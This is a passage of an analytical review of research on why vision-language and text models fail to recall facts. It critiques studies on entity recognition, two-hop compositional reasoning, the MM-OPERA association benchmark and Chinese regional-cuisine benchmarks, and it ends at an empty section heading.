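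The studies also test different facts. Vo and colleagues ask how tall a sweet cherry tree grows (15 to 32 metres) and where the West Indian fuzzy chiton, a small sea animal, lives. Small models may never have learned such facts. When Vo and colleagues' models passed the recognition test but answered wrongly, adding the name corrected between 17% and 36% of the answers, depending on the model and the dataset. Min and colleagues' models could supply the fact when given the name for 85% of the entities they had misrecognised. Vo and colleagues did not give the name and ask for the fact when a model failed the recognition test, so their results do not show how many facts the models had stored about those entities.

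### What a name adds in larger and smaller models

*Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 models on the same questions and shows how much results vary between them. The pictures often contain several people or things. One group of questions describes one of them, for instance by clothing, and asks for a fact about it. The models answered from the picture alone, then with the entity's name, and then with the Wikipedia sentence that contains the answer. The last column below, calculated from the first two, gives the net reduction in wrong answers.

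| Model | Picture only | With name | With Wikipedia sentence | Wrong answers corrected by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2% | 88.4% | 89.9% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.8% | 77.0% | 88.9% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7% | 68.6% | 85.0% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.9% | 63.7% | 91.0% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well when given the name as when given the answer, so it can't have lacked many of these facts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also in the decision-tree study, gained another 27 points from the Wikipedia sentence. For this smaller model, facts it couldn't produce even when given the name were about as large a problem as everything the name fixed. This fits both of the studies that disagree. Missing or inaccessible facts hold back small models on obscure questions, and as models learn more facts, more of the remaining failures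 come from getting from the picture to the name.

Ma, Liu and colleagues attribute the gain from providing the name to better recognition, but they did not check whether the models had already recognised the entities. The name would also help a model that recognised the entity but failed to recall the fact, so the gain includes recall failures. It may also include answers that models withheld. Many of the pictures show celebrities, and OpenAI has trained earlier models to decline to identify people from their faces, which may partly explain GPT-5.4's low score without names.

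Giving the model the name raised average accuracy by only about one point when the answer was something visible, such as what a person wore at a particular event. Knowing who someone is does not help much if the model never learned what they looked like on that occasion.

*GraphSeer* seems to show an even smaller effect of naming. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-27B answered at most 14% of questions correctly from names, and only two or three percentage points fewer from photographs. The low scores by name are weak evidence that the model lacked the facts, because the benchmarks come from databases of linked facts and an answer counted only if it matched one that the researchers had held out. If a film has ten actors in the database and one is held out, naming any of the other nine counts as wrong. Scores this low also leave little room for a gap between photographs and names to appear.

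*GraphSeer* is also a retrieval system built on this model. It links the photograph to an entity in the database, then ranks possible answers. Giving the system the correct entity improved its ranking score by at most 7%, and the paper concludes that most errors are in recall. These errors include missing facts as well as facts that the model fails to recall. The system was also trained on links that were often wrong, so it may have learned not to rely on them.

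### Which errors are failures of recall

*VisualSimpleQA* (2025) pairs questions about images with text versions. One question asks when the brand on a large billboard announced its commitment to precious metals, and its text version asks the same about Piaget. A model that answers only the text version correctly may have failed to read the lettering on the billboard, which would be a failure of sight (an error about what is visible). Counting every gap between a model's results with pictures and with names as poor recall would include this error.

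A model can misrecognise something because it fails to see the image properly, but also because it fails to use what it has learned about the thing's appearance. Shown an aerial picture of the Dead Sea, Qwen3.5-9B mistook the evaporation ponds at the southern end for a system of channels and identified the lake as the Sea of Galilee. After further training that included no pictures of the Dead Sea, it recognised the ponds and named the lake correctly, so it had evidently learned what distinguishes the Dead Sea before this training and had failed to use it.

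Min and colleagues found many pictures that a model identified correctly in only some of eight attempts. They infer that the model has the knowledge to recognise these entities and that its thinking is at fault when it fails. If so, some recognition failures are failures to use stored knowledge of what an entity looks like. One right answer in eight could also be a lucky guess among a few candidates, so the evidence is stronger for entities that a model names correctly most of the time. However, models have more trouble naming rare entities in WorldVQA, a benchmark that Min and colleagues also use, and its developers attribute this to a lack of knowledge about those entities.

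A strict recall failure requires both correct recognition and a stored fact. The "unrecallable fact" class comes closest to this, but it also includes two other kinds of error. In some cases, such as the hypothetical moth, the model would confirm the entity's name but could not produce it. In others, the name hints at the answer. For example, one question asks which country the Gerasimov Institute of Cinematography is in, and a model that has never heard of the institute could guess Russia from the surname.

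Retesting only the wrong answers adds a further bias. A model whose answers vary will correct some of them by chance, while the retest misses questions that the model got right the first time but would get wrong the second. Asking the original question twice would show how many of the corrections are due to the name.

For these reasons, 13% to 21% is probably an overestimate of the recall failures that a name would correct. The total number of recall failures could still be higher, because the "unknown fact" class may include stored facts that the models cannot recall even from a name. The picture would not be the cause of those failures. Finding them would require a storage test like the one Calderon and colleagues used, in which the model first reads the text that leads up to the fact.

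### Predicting the cause and choosing a repair

Vo and colleagues also trained probes to predict each branch of the tree from the model's hidden states before it answered. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when a probe ranks the cases it is meant to detect above the others.

| What the probe predicts | Best average score | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
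| Whether the model recognises the entity | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Whether it answers correctly after recognising the entity | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Whether a wrong answer is an unknown or an unrecallable fact | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The hidden state at the last picture token best predicted recognition, and those at the last eight tokens of the prompt best predicted whether the answer would be right. But no probe reliably distinguished unrecallable facts from unknown ones. If many "unknown" facts are actually stored, the two classes may not differ much inside the model. The labels are also noisy, which would lower any probe's score.

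A fourth probe separated pictures of unfamiliar entities from pictures that the researchers had blurred, compressed and otherwise damaged until the model stopped recognising them. It scored 97.0, against 31.4 for random guessing. Since only one group contained damaged pictures, the probe may simply have detected the damage.

The researchers then had GPT-5 make a repair based on the predicted failure. It restored the picture, identified the entity, rewrote the question to include the name the original model had given, or supplied relevant facts. The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points, for example from 31.0% to 63.9% for Gemma 3 12B on PopVQA.

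In most cases, the largest part of this gain came from questions for which GPT-5 had supplied facts. A model with relevant facts in its prompt should do better even if the probe has misidentified the cause of its error, so the gain is weak evidence that the diagnoses were right. A better test would give every question the same repair, or assign repairs at random, and compare the results. The rewritten questions are better evidence about recall, because they add no facts and no outside identification of the entity.

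## Questions that need several stored facts from different subjects

To answer a question about a photograph, a model has to find a name and then a fact, and some text-only questions require a similar chain. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the prompt doesn't mention, and then to Yoko Ono. Such questions test how well models chain stored facts when they don't have to recognise a picture. Other questions don't specify which facts are needed. In MM-OPERA, for example, a model sees two pictures and has to say what connects them.

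### The compositionality gap

Press and colleagues tried in 2023 to separate the chaining of facts from the recall of each one, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) recount in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They asked models two-step questions and also asked for the two facts separately. The compositionality gap is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it can supply both facts:

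gap = two-step questions with a wrong answer / two-step questions for which the model knows both facts

If a model knows both facts for 600 questions and answers 240 of these questions correctly, its gap is 360/600, or 60%.

Press and colleagues found a significant gap between several models' ability to recall separate facts and their ability to combine them, and the gap persisted in models with up to 175 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that success at combining facts varied greatly between subjects. In 2025, they reported that memorised answers explained most of this success.

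When a model has stored two facts and can recall each one when asked, but wrongly answers a question that needs both, the error is a recall failure. Correct answers are harder to interpret. Texts about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so a model could name her as the spouse of the song's performer without recalling that John Lennon performed it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude such shortcuts by also giving each model the prompts "The spouse of Imagine is" and "The spouse of the performer is". They dropped the question if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to either.

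### Running out of layers

A model answering a chained question, such as "Who is married to the performer of 'Imagine'?", can have the same problem as one that recognizes a picture late. By the time it identifies Lennon as the performer, it may have passed the layers that store facts about him. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that stores the song's performer in layer 20 and Lennon's spouse in layer 10. After identifying Lennon in layer 20, the model cannot return to layer 10 to retrieve his spouse.

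Biran and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters for this problem. They built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, a public database, and compared the questions each model got right with those inside its compositionality gap. To find out when a model had identified Lennon, they copied hidden states from the end of the song's title into a separate prompt that led the model to describe the entity they contained. They used the same method to look for Ono at the last token. Their other tests included blocking attention from the title to the last token to find out when information moved between them. The table shows average layers for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers.

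| Event | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The performer is readable at the song title | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information moves from the title to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| The spouse is readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

When the model answered wrongly, information seems to have left the title before the model had identified the performer there. The performer was readable at the title in 46% of cases for both right and wrong answers, so this model did not miss that first fact more often when it answered wrongly.

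The pattern is less clear across all six models. In two of them, the performer became readable slightly earlier when the answer was wrong. The early movement of information may also be partly due to the method. For right answers, Biran and colleagues counted a block as effective only if it made the answer wrong, but for wrong answers they counted any change in the text.

The steps don't always appear in the expected order. In three of the six models, when the answer was right, the spouse became readable at the last token earlier, on average, than the performer did. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions more generally whether models work through the steps in the order of their layers.

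Back-patching gave stronger support for the idea that models run out of layers. Copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the token. But an answer counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. With so many attempts, some corrections could be accidental, and a control that patched in unrelated hidden states equally often would show how many.

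Balesni and colleagues directly tested whether the order in which facts are stored across layers explains the failures. They reasoned that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the order would be right for about half of all questions, so wrong ordering alone should still leave accuracy at around 50%. Accuracy should be higher if models store facts in more than one place, as Hochman and colleagues found for most of the facts they tested. Balesni and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on invented facts, putting the facts for the first step into layers 0–12 and those for the second step into layers 12–24. The model still answered two-step questions at chance level, so storing the facts in the right order was not enough.

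### Facts learned apart and together

In their main experiment, Balesni and colleagues used 693 chains of two invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on both facts in every chain, with 30 paraphrases. For 450 chains, the training also included the two-step question (where was Russ's spouse born?), answered both directly and with the steps written out. They tested the models on the other 243 chains.

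All four models learned the single facts. They did well on new two-step questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. In the two models where the researchers could measure it, the right city was then about as probable as a randomly chosen one. Extra training to make "Hay" readable in layer 10 worked for the training questions but not for new ones.

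Llama 3 8B did better when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. This is weak evidence that the model chained the facts because, as Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, it could have learned to go straight from the start of the chain, Russ, to its end, Showing. The model also did better when both facts were in the prompt, but then it didn't have to recall them.

Much better evidence comes from an experiment in which Llama 3 8B learned invented facts about fictional people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. The researchers then asked about the creator of Nadia's favourite language. The model already knew about that creator, Martin Odersky, from its original training, but no text had ever connected him with Nadia. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, but it answered only roughly 20% of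 the two-step questions correctly. It therefore combined the facts in at most about 31% of the cases where it knew both, which is a compositionality gap of around 69%.

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the model fails because of how it represents the name in the middle of the chain. The model learns to output "Hay" when it trains on "Russ is married to Hay", and to use "Hay" as an input when it trains on "Hay was born in Showing". The hidden state that leads to the output "Hay" may not match the key that the written name would match. This is the same indexing problem, except that the model produces the faulty cue itself. Writing the name down solves the problem because the name then becomes an input. It isn't clear why the model succeeds when one of the facts is real.

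In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) offer a possible answer. They extended the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li by giving each of 100,000 people a closest friend and an enemy. Small models trained on these texts correctly answered about 97% of questions that needed one fact, but only about 1% of questions that needed two, such as "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

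Karmim and colleagues then added training text that combined facts about some of the people, in nine formats. Accuracy on two-step questions about these people rose to as much as 76%, even when the later fine-tuning had not covered them. Accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every format for people who never appeared in the added text. Text that always named the friend didn't help either group unless the researchers mixed it with text that left the name out.

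Karmim and colleagues conclude that models can chain facts only about people they have seen in combined contexts. However, the successful models may not have been chaining facts. If the added text gives the birth date of Zinedine's closest friend without naming the friend, a model can store the date as a fact about Zinedine. The researchers themselves suggest that the models learned associations for particular people instead of a general method.

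The conclusion also has to fit the Scala experiment, where Nadia had never appeared in a combined context. The results may differ because of the entity in the middle of the chain. Scala appears on the web in many kinds of text, probably including some that refer to it without naming it, whereas a friend in the untreated group appeared only in plain biographies. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly reports that models combined facts reliably when the second step resembled their training data but failed when it did not, even if they knew both facts. It proposes models that pass hidden states through the same layers repeatedly, so that a name found in a late layer can still reach a look-up in an early one.

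### What frontier models can do without writing out steps

Most of these experiments used small models or facts added after the original training. Allen-Zhu (2026), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained general-purpose models with up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Every model scored at least 99% when asked directly for a person's birth year. When the models had to find the birth year through another person, most scored close to chance, and only the largest reached about 50%. That advantage mostly disappeared after 500 tokens of background text. The near-perfect scores on direct questions suggest that the prompt supplied the birth years. If so, the models struggled to chain facts even when they didn't have to recall them.

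Much larger models do better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately. He chose facts that texts would rarely mention together and kept the success rate of simple guessing below 5%.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
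|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain because users can't switch off its thinking. Greenblatt wrote the start of its replies and counted any response that contained thinking as wrong, but he allows for a small chance that some thinking was hidden from him.

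Subtracting these accuracies from 100% does not give the compositionality gap, because some of the errors must come from missing facts. The questions cover topics such as past Miss America winners. When the questions used better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell to 53%.

Two other sets of questions isolate the effect of chaining better. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died, Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% right and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. A model can look up both facts at the same time. When he asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the scores dropped to 7.3% and 36.0%. Frontier models know the elements by number, so the difficulty is in starting another look-up from a result they haven't written down.

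The scores for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in the table also depended on meaningless extra text. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Repeating the question had a similar effect in other models. Extra tokens give a model more hidden states but no more layers, and a result computed in a late layer at one token still can't reach an early layer at the next. A shortage of layers therefore can't be the only limit on these scores.

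Pictures should make these chains harder. If a photograph of Tesla replaces his name in the question about the element, a multimodal model has to take three steps instead of two. Models such as the LLaVA family already lose accuracy on a single fact when a picture replaces the name, so they would have little capacity left for another look-up.

### Finding the connection

In a chained question, the wording tells the model which facts to look up: the performer, then the spouse. MM-OPERA removes this help. Its 11,497 items cover two tasks:

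- **Remote-Item Association (8,021 items):** The model sees two items and has to find what connects them. An armadillo and a piece of Kevlar fabric, for example, share a protective function.
- **In-Context Association (3,476 items):** The model has to find the connection between two pictures and apply it to a third. A bald eagle and a basketball stand for the national symbol of the United States and a sport invented there. Given a lion, the model should propose football, for England.

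About a third of the questions and reference answers come from the Remote Associates Test, in which people find a word that links three others. Volunteers collected or wrote most of the rest.

A language model, usually GPT-4o, compares each response with the reference answer and awards 0 to 4 points:

- **4:** accurate and as insightful as the reference answer
- **3:** reasonable but incomplete
- **2:** relevant but too broad or shallow
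- **1:** vague or uncertain
- **0:** contains factual errors or inventions

On a sample of 300 responses, GPT-4o gave the same score as human raters 78% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

Huang and colleagues also score the individual steps of an explanation. For each step t, a language model rates how reasonable it is (R) and how clearly it distinguishes concepts (D), both from 0 to 1, and whether it shows knowledge of the subject (K, either 0 or 1). The score of a step and the total are

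s(t) = 0.9 × R × D + 0.1 × K

S = 0.9 × s(1) + 0.9² × s(2) + 0.9³ × s(3) + …

One example in the judge's instructions connects the Burj Khalifa in Dubai with the Canton Tower in Guangzhou. The model answered that both are among the tallest structures. The example rates both steps R = 0.95 and K = 1, with D = 0.86 for the first and D = 0.85 for the second. This gives s(1) = 0.835 and s(2) = 0.827, so S = 0.752 + 0.670 = 1.42.

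Huang and colleagues intend the factor of 0.9 to favour efficient reasoning, but an extra step can never lower the total. A perfect one-step explanation scores 0.9, and a mediocre two-step explanation can easily score higher. The example also shows that a model can score well on its steps without finding the intended connection, which was that both towers were completed in 2010.

### Scores of models and people

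The table gives the average score as a percentage of the maximum and the share of responses that received 4 points.

| Model | Two items: average | Two items: 4 points | Pattern: average | Pattern: 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.1% | 23.9% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 60.3% | 19.9% | 61.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 10.9% | 58.3% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.9% | 7.9% | 51.1% | 1.4% |
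| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.3% | 9.0% | 42.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.3% | 5.4% | 53.5% | 1.1% |
| Students | 61.9% | 22.8% | 68.7% | 31.7% |

Most of the differences don't show in the averages, because a bland response gets 2 points, which counts as 50%. GPT-4o, for example, got 2 points for answering that a face made of Oreo cookies and a castle landscape that hid a QR code both showed "creativity", although the intended link was hidden symbols.

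Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the models are far below humans is true of the pattern task, but on the two-item task Gemini 2.5 Pro received 4 points slightly more often than the students did. The 24 students also answered only 921 questions, which the researchers chose for relying on widely accessible knowledge, while the models were tested on the whole benchmark.

Some reference answers are also doubtful. In the example with the towers, the reference answer for the other pair gives 1886 as the opening year of both the Statue of Liberty and the Eiffel Tower, but the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. Another item pairs C major with "see" because "C" and "see" sound alike, but gives "glee" as the answer for G major. A model that doesn't give these answers has not necessarily failed to recall a fact.

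Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse on average than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Huang and colleagues attribute to caution. In a sample of 500 two-item questions, Pro got 1 point almost 20% of the time, often for calling the items "unrelated", compared with under 10% for Flash. If Pro's extra 1-point answers had earned 2 points, its average would have risen by about 2.5 points, which is most of the 3.6-point gap between the models on this sample but only a quarter of the gap on the full set. Pro also gave slightly more top-scoring answers than Flash. The scoring penalises caution, since an answer that reports no connection gets fewer points than one that offers a superficial connection.

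### Whether the models knew the missing facts

For their error analysis, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 responses with at most 2 points from each of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash on both tasks. They assigned causes to each response:

| Cause | Share of sampled low-scoring responses |
|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53% |
| Knowledge retrieval gap | 48% |
| Perceptual misalignment | 45% |
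| Limited insight and excessive caution | 23% |

The shares add up to well over 100% because many poor responses had several causes. The researchers judged that failed retrieval contributed to 48% of poor responses, though it was not necessarily the main cause in each.

Huang and colleagues also don't report a separate test of whether the models knew the facts. In the Sanmao case, Gemini 1.5 Flash received 0 points for inventing a story. The only cause listed is a retrieval gap, but the model may never have learned about the cartoon book.

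Gemini 1.5 Pro's response about the peach basket received 2 points, although the model correctly described the basket and the hoop. It has very likely stored the origin of basketball, since many texts describe it. But it may have recalled this fact and used another connection instead, because the question did not require a historical one. A low score on an open-ended question can therefore occur either because a model failed to recall a fact or because it used a different one.

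Two of Huang and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the pictures cause many of the low scores. In one, they replaced the pictures with written descriptions for 400 two-item questions and tested the same three models. Scores rose by at least one point for 33% to 46% of the questions and fell for fewer than 13%. A description can also point out the detail that matters, such as that a basket is a peach basket, so difficulty seeing the pictures doesn't explain the whole gain. In the other experiment, they used different pictures of the same two concepts. Within each group of matching pictures, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores varied by 1.2 points on average and GPT-4o's by 0.4. The models had the same stored facts each time, so missing facts can't explain this variation, although some of it may be random.

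A rebus puzzle represents a phrase through the arrangement of words and pictures. The solutions are mostly idioms, proverbs and titles, which multimodal models almost certainly know. In *Reasoning Riddles*, Movva (2025) gave 221 rebus puzzles to o3, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. With hints about the type of puzzle and the theme of the solution, the models solved 70% of the puzzles that required one skill, such as reading spatial arrangements, and 53% of those that required two. Movva attributes the drop to difficulty in coordinating skills, but puzzles with more parts may simply be harder to see and interpret.

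The hints resemble the category names that Tulving and Pearlstone gave their students, but they had a much smaller effect. They raised accuracy by about 11 points for Claude Opus 4, five for Claude Sonnet 4 and less than one for o3. For o3, at least, working out what kind of phrase to look for was not the main obstacle. But the puzzles came from public websites, so the models may have seen some of the solutions in training.

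The newest models in these two studies date from 2025, and chaining improved so much between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro that the scores are a poor guide to what models can connect at the end of 2026. Both studies also told the models that there was something to find. The students in the experiment with the marrying minister did not benefit from a clue they had read unless someone told them to use it. A model could likewise do well on MM-OPERA and still fail to notice a useful link between two distant fields when nobody asks for one. Testing this would require problems that can be solved with a fact from another field, a separate check that the model knows the fact, and a prompt that doesn't mention a connection.

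## Cultural knowledge that models show in words but not from pictures

In several studies of cultural knowledge, researchers ask a model about the same thing once in words and once with a picture, as Cohen and colleagues did with celebrities and landmarks. Many of the cultural questions are about a kind of thing, such as a dish or a musical instrument, and two cooks' versions of the same dish can look quite different. Models usually do better when the question names the thing, and researchers have concluded that the models have the knowledge but a picture does not activate it. This follows only if the model recognised what the picture shows and the name does not contain clues that the picture lacks.

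### Dishes and their regional cuisines

*CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 587 dishes from MeishiChina, a Chinese recipe website. Each dish has a picture of the finished food, pictures of the cooking steps, a list of ingredients and written instructions. In the standard questions, a model has to match these, for example by choosing the name of a pictured dish from four options. Leading models got 94% to 97% right.

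The researchers then showed eight models pictures of 189 Chinese dishes and asked which of four regional cuisines each belonged to. The four options came from a list of 16, including Sichuan, Cantonese and Shandong. Scores fell to between 38% and 56%, where guessing would give 25%. Seven of the eight models did worse with pictures of the cooking steps than with pictures of the finished dish, even though the steps show ingredients and techniques that the finished dish may hide.

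Finally, the researchers gave three models only the name of each dish, without the picture, and all three improved. The researchers had first deleted words such as "Sichuan" from 20 of the names.

| Model | Standard matching questions | Cuisine from the dish's name | Cuisine from the finished dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 69.8% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.1% | 68.8% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.7% (K2.5) | 67.2% | 59.8% |

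Zeng and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is "present but cannot be activated through visual input". They give most weight to the drop in accuracy from about 97% to at most 56%, because both kinds of question have four options. But most of that drop occurs before any picture is involved. GPT-5 loses 27 points when the question changes from matching to identifying a cuisine from the dish's name, and another 12 when a picture replaces the name. The 27-point loss means that the cuisine question is harder, or that the models have stored less about cuisines.

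People also find the cuisine questions hard. Five people with different culinary backgrounds averaged 61.2% on 100 of them. The researchers compare the models with a human score of 69.0%, but that is the five people's majority vote, which pools their knowledge. The best models scored 56.1%, which is 13 points below the vote but only five below the average person, and with so few questions the five-point gap could be due to chance.

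### Did the models recognise the dish?

In a follow-up with 177 of the dishes, Zeng and colleagues told models to identify each dish, consider its ingredients and techniques, and then choose a cuisine. In another version, they gave models the dish's name along with the picture.

| Model | Picture only | Picture, step by step | Picture and name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 59.3% | 67.8% |
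| Qwen3.6-Plus | 58.3% | 59.3% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 43.5% | 45.2% | 57.1% |

The researchers infer that the models fail because they can't access their knowledge, not because they reason too little. The small gain from step-by-step instructions is weak support for this, because GPT-5 reasons before answering even without them. Qwen3.6-Plus may also have been reasoning in the first column. Its score there is seven points higher than in the earlier test, and leaving out 12 dishes could have raised it by at most about four. On finished dishes and cooking steps combined, GPT-5 scored 53.2% in its usual setting and 57.1% when set to reason more, so reasoning may help somewhat more than the table suggests.

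The gain from adding the name is larger, but it has two possible explanations. The model may have recognised the dish but failed to recall its cuisine, or it may not have recognised the dish at all. Venhoff and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by discarding pictures that a model misidentified. The standard matching questions can't rule it out here, because choosing a dish's name from four options is much easier than producing it.

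A rough calculation shows that failed recognition could be enough. Suppose GPT-5 recognises a share r of the dishes and names their cuisines as accurately as it does from the name, and guesses at random for the rest. Its score from pictures would be

0.698 × r + 0.25 × (1 − r)

This equals the observed 58.2% if r is 0.74. The same calculation gives an r of 0.60 for Qwen3.6-Plus and 0.82 for Kimi K2.6. If these models can name between 60% and 82% of the dishes unaided, a failure of recall isn't needed to explain their scores. Zeng and colleagues are right if the models can name nearly all of them. Asking the models to name the dishes would show which is the case.

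### Red chilli oil and random errors

Accuracy averaged 78.4% for Sichuan dishes and 18.8% for Anhui dishes over 11 runs with ten models. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to the red chilli oil and peppercorns in Sichuan cooking, since Anhui dishes such as slow-braised ham with bamboo shoots have no such obvious markers. They conclude that models rely on visual shortcuts instead of cultural reasoning.

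The Anhui figure comes from only seven dishes. Shandong is a better example because it has 32, and its average is 29.5%, barely above guessing. It is also unclear why chilli oil should count as a shortcut. Seasoning is part of what makes a dish Sichuanese, and a person identifying a cuisine from a photograph would use it too. Models may also know more about Sichuan dishes, or choose "Sichuan" whenever it is an option. Scoring each cuisine separately from the names alone would help, because better knowledge should raise Sichuan's score there too.

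The researchers also argue from the wrong answers that the models were guessing. They grouped the 16 cuisines into five families, such as Sichuan, Hunan and Guizhou. A model with partial knowledge should confuse related cuisines more often than unrelated ones. Across the 11 runs, between 9.8% and 22.4% of errors stayed within the right family, and they put the rate for random errors at 18.1%. The share did not differ significantly from that rate in nine runs and was lower in the other two.

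However, the 18.1% appears to be based on wrong options drawn at random from the other 15 cuisines, which would give about 17.5% given the number of dishes in each cuisine. But according to the paper's appendix, at least one of the three wrong options came from the same family as the correct answer. If so, a model choosing at random among the wrong options would pick a related cuisine about 32% of the time (slightly less than a third, because Northwestern cuisine has no relatives on the list). Every model would then have confused related cuisines less often than chance, which neither guessing nor partial knowledge would produce. Until someone checks the options in the published questions, this test is weak evidence of how the models reached their wrong answers.

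### Clues in names and pictures

A dish's name can reveal its cuisine even without the word "Sichuan". One of the cleaned names was still "red-oil wontons", and the researchers themselves associate red oil with Sichuan. Other Chinese dish names may contain a city, an ingredient or a technique. A model could use such clues without having stored anything about the dish, so the 67% to 70% from names may overstate how many cuisines the models know. Testing models on invented names with similar clues would show how often they can guess the cuisine from the clues alone.

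Pictures can also contain more clues than words. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 models could tell which of four regions a food, sport or custom belonged to, using either its name or a picture. The models averaged 52.0% from names and 69.8% from pictures, the reverse of the result for Chinese dishes. GPT-4o scored 63.4% from names and 92.0% from pictures.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated the pictures from prompts that included the region, so it may have added clothes, tableware or buildings typical of that region. A model could then identify the region without recognising the food. Yet models did about as well with real photographs selected by people, so such clues may not be limited to generated images. The models answered 42.2% of the questions correctly in both forms, so they got about 10% right only from the name and 28% right only from the picture. A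 difference between the two forms can therefore reflect the information each one contains, as well as how the model retrieves a stored fact.

### What a four-way score predicts for yes/no questions

Zeng and colleagues also found that models did much worse on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture shows a named dish, than on questions with four options. GPT-5 scored 78.6% on the yes-or-no questions, compared with 96.8% on the four-option ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.5% compared with 96.2%. The researchers argue that the models have the knowledge but cannot apply it without options to compare, though they acknowledge that the format could account for some of the difference.

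Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements under uncertainty, can estimate how much. It assumes that each pairing of a picture and a label gives the model some amount of evidence that they match. The evidence follows a normal distribution, and its average is d′ standard deviations higher for right pairings than for wrong ones. On a four-way question, the model chooses the option with the most evidence, so

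P(right) = ∫ φ(x − d′) Φ(x)³ dx

where φ is the standard normal curve and Φ(x) is the area under it to the left of x. On a yes/no question, the model says yes if the evidence exceeds a threshold c. The formulas, which *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies to a memory test for people, are

P(yes, right pairing) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

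P(yes, wrong pairing) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

With c = 0, the model has no bias towards either answer.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) converted the four-way scores of small language models in this way and found that 94.5% corresponds to a d′ of 2.85 and 97.5% to 3.31. GPT-5's 96.8% gives a d′ of about 3.2, which predicts 94% on unbiased yes/no questions, and the prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 is also about 94%. The change of format alone should therefore lower these models' scores by only two or three points, but they fell by 18 and 24.

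A bias toward answering "no" accounts for part of the rest. Models answered "no" to between 58% and 65% of the questions, although the right answer to half of them was "yes". For a model that answers "no" 65% of the time, the predicted score falls to about 85%. This is close to the 81.4% scored by GPT-5.5, the best model on the yes/no questions, but still well above the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

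The yes/no questions also cover harder material. Four of the ten yes/no tasks ask about cuisine, such as whether two dishes share one, and none of the four-way tasks do. GPT-5 would get its overall score if it averaged 94% on the other six tasks and about 55% on the four cuisine tasks. An average that low is possible, since the reported score for judging whether two dishes share a cuisine is 57.8%.

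Different material can't explain everything, though. The reported score is only 58.6% on yes/no questions about whether cooking pictures matched a list of ingredients, whereas even GPT-5 Nano got 91% on the version with four lists to choose from. Picking the best of four lists only requires comparing them, but a yes/no answer requires a threshold for how close a match must be. That threshold may well be different for ingredients than for names.

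Something similar happens with plain text. Llama 3 8B chose the right answer to 97.5% of Cacioli's four-option trivia questions. When it wrote its own answers, the probability it gave them distinguished right from wrong with a sensitivity of only 1.39, equivalent to about 76% on unbiased yes/no questions. The tasks differ, because a model is likely to give its own mistakes high probability, and the automatic grader marked many right answers wrong. Still, even without a picture, a model can score nearly perfectly on four-option questions and be much worse at judging single answers. A nearly perfect four-option score is therefore poor evidence that a model has knowledge it fails to use.

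### Describing a thing and recognising it

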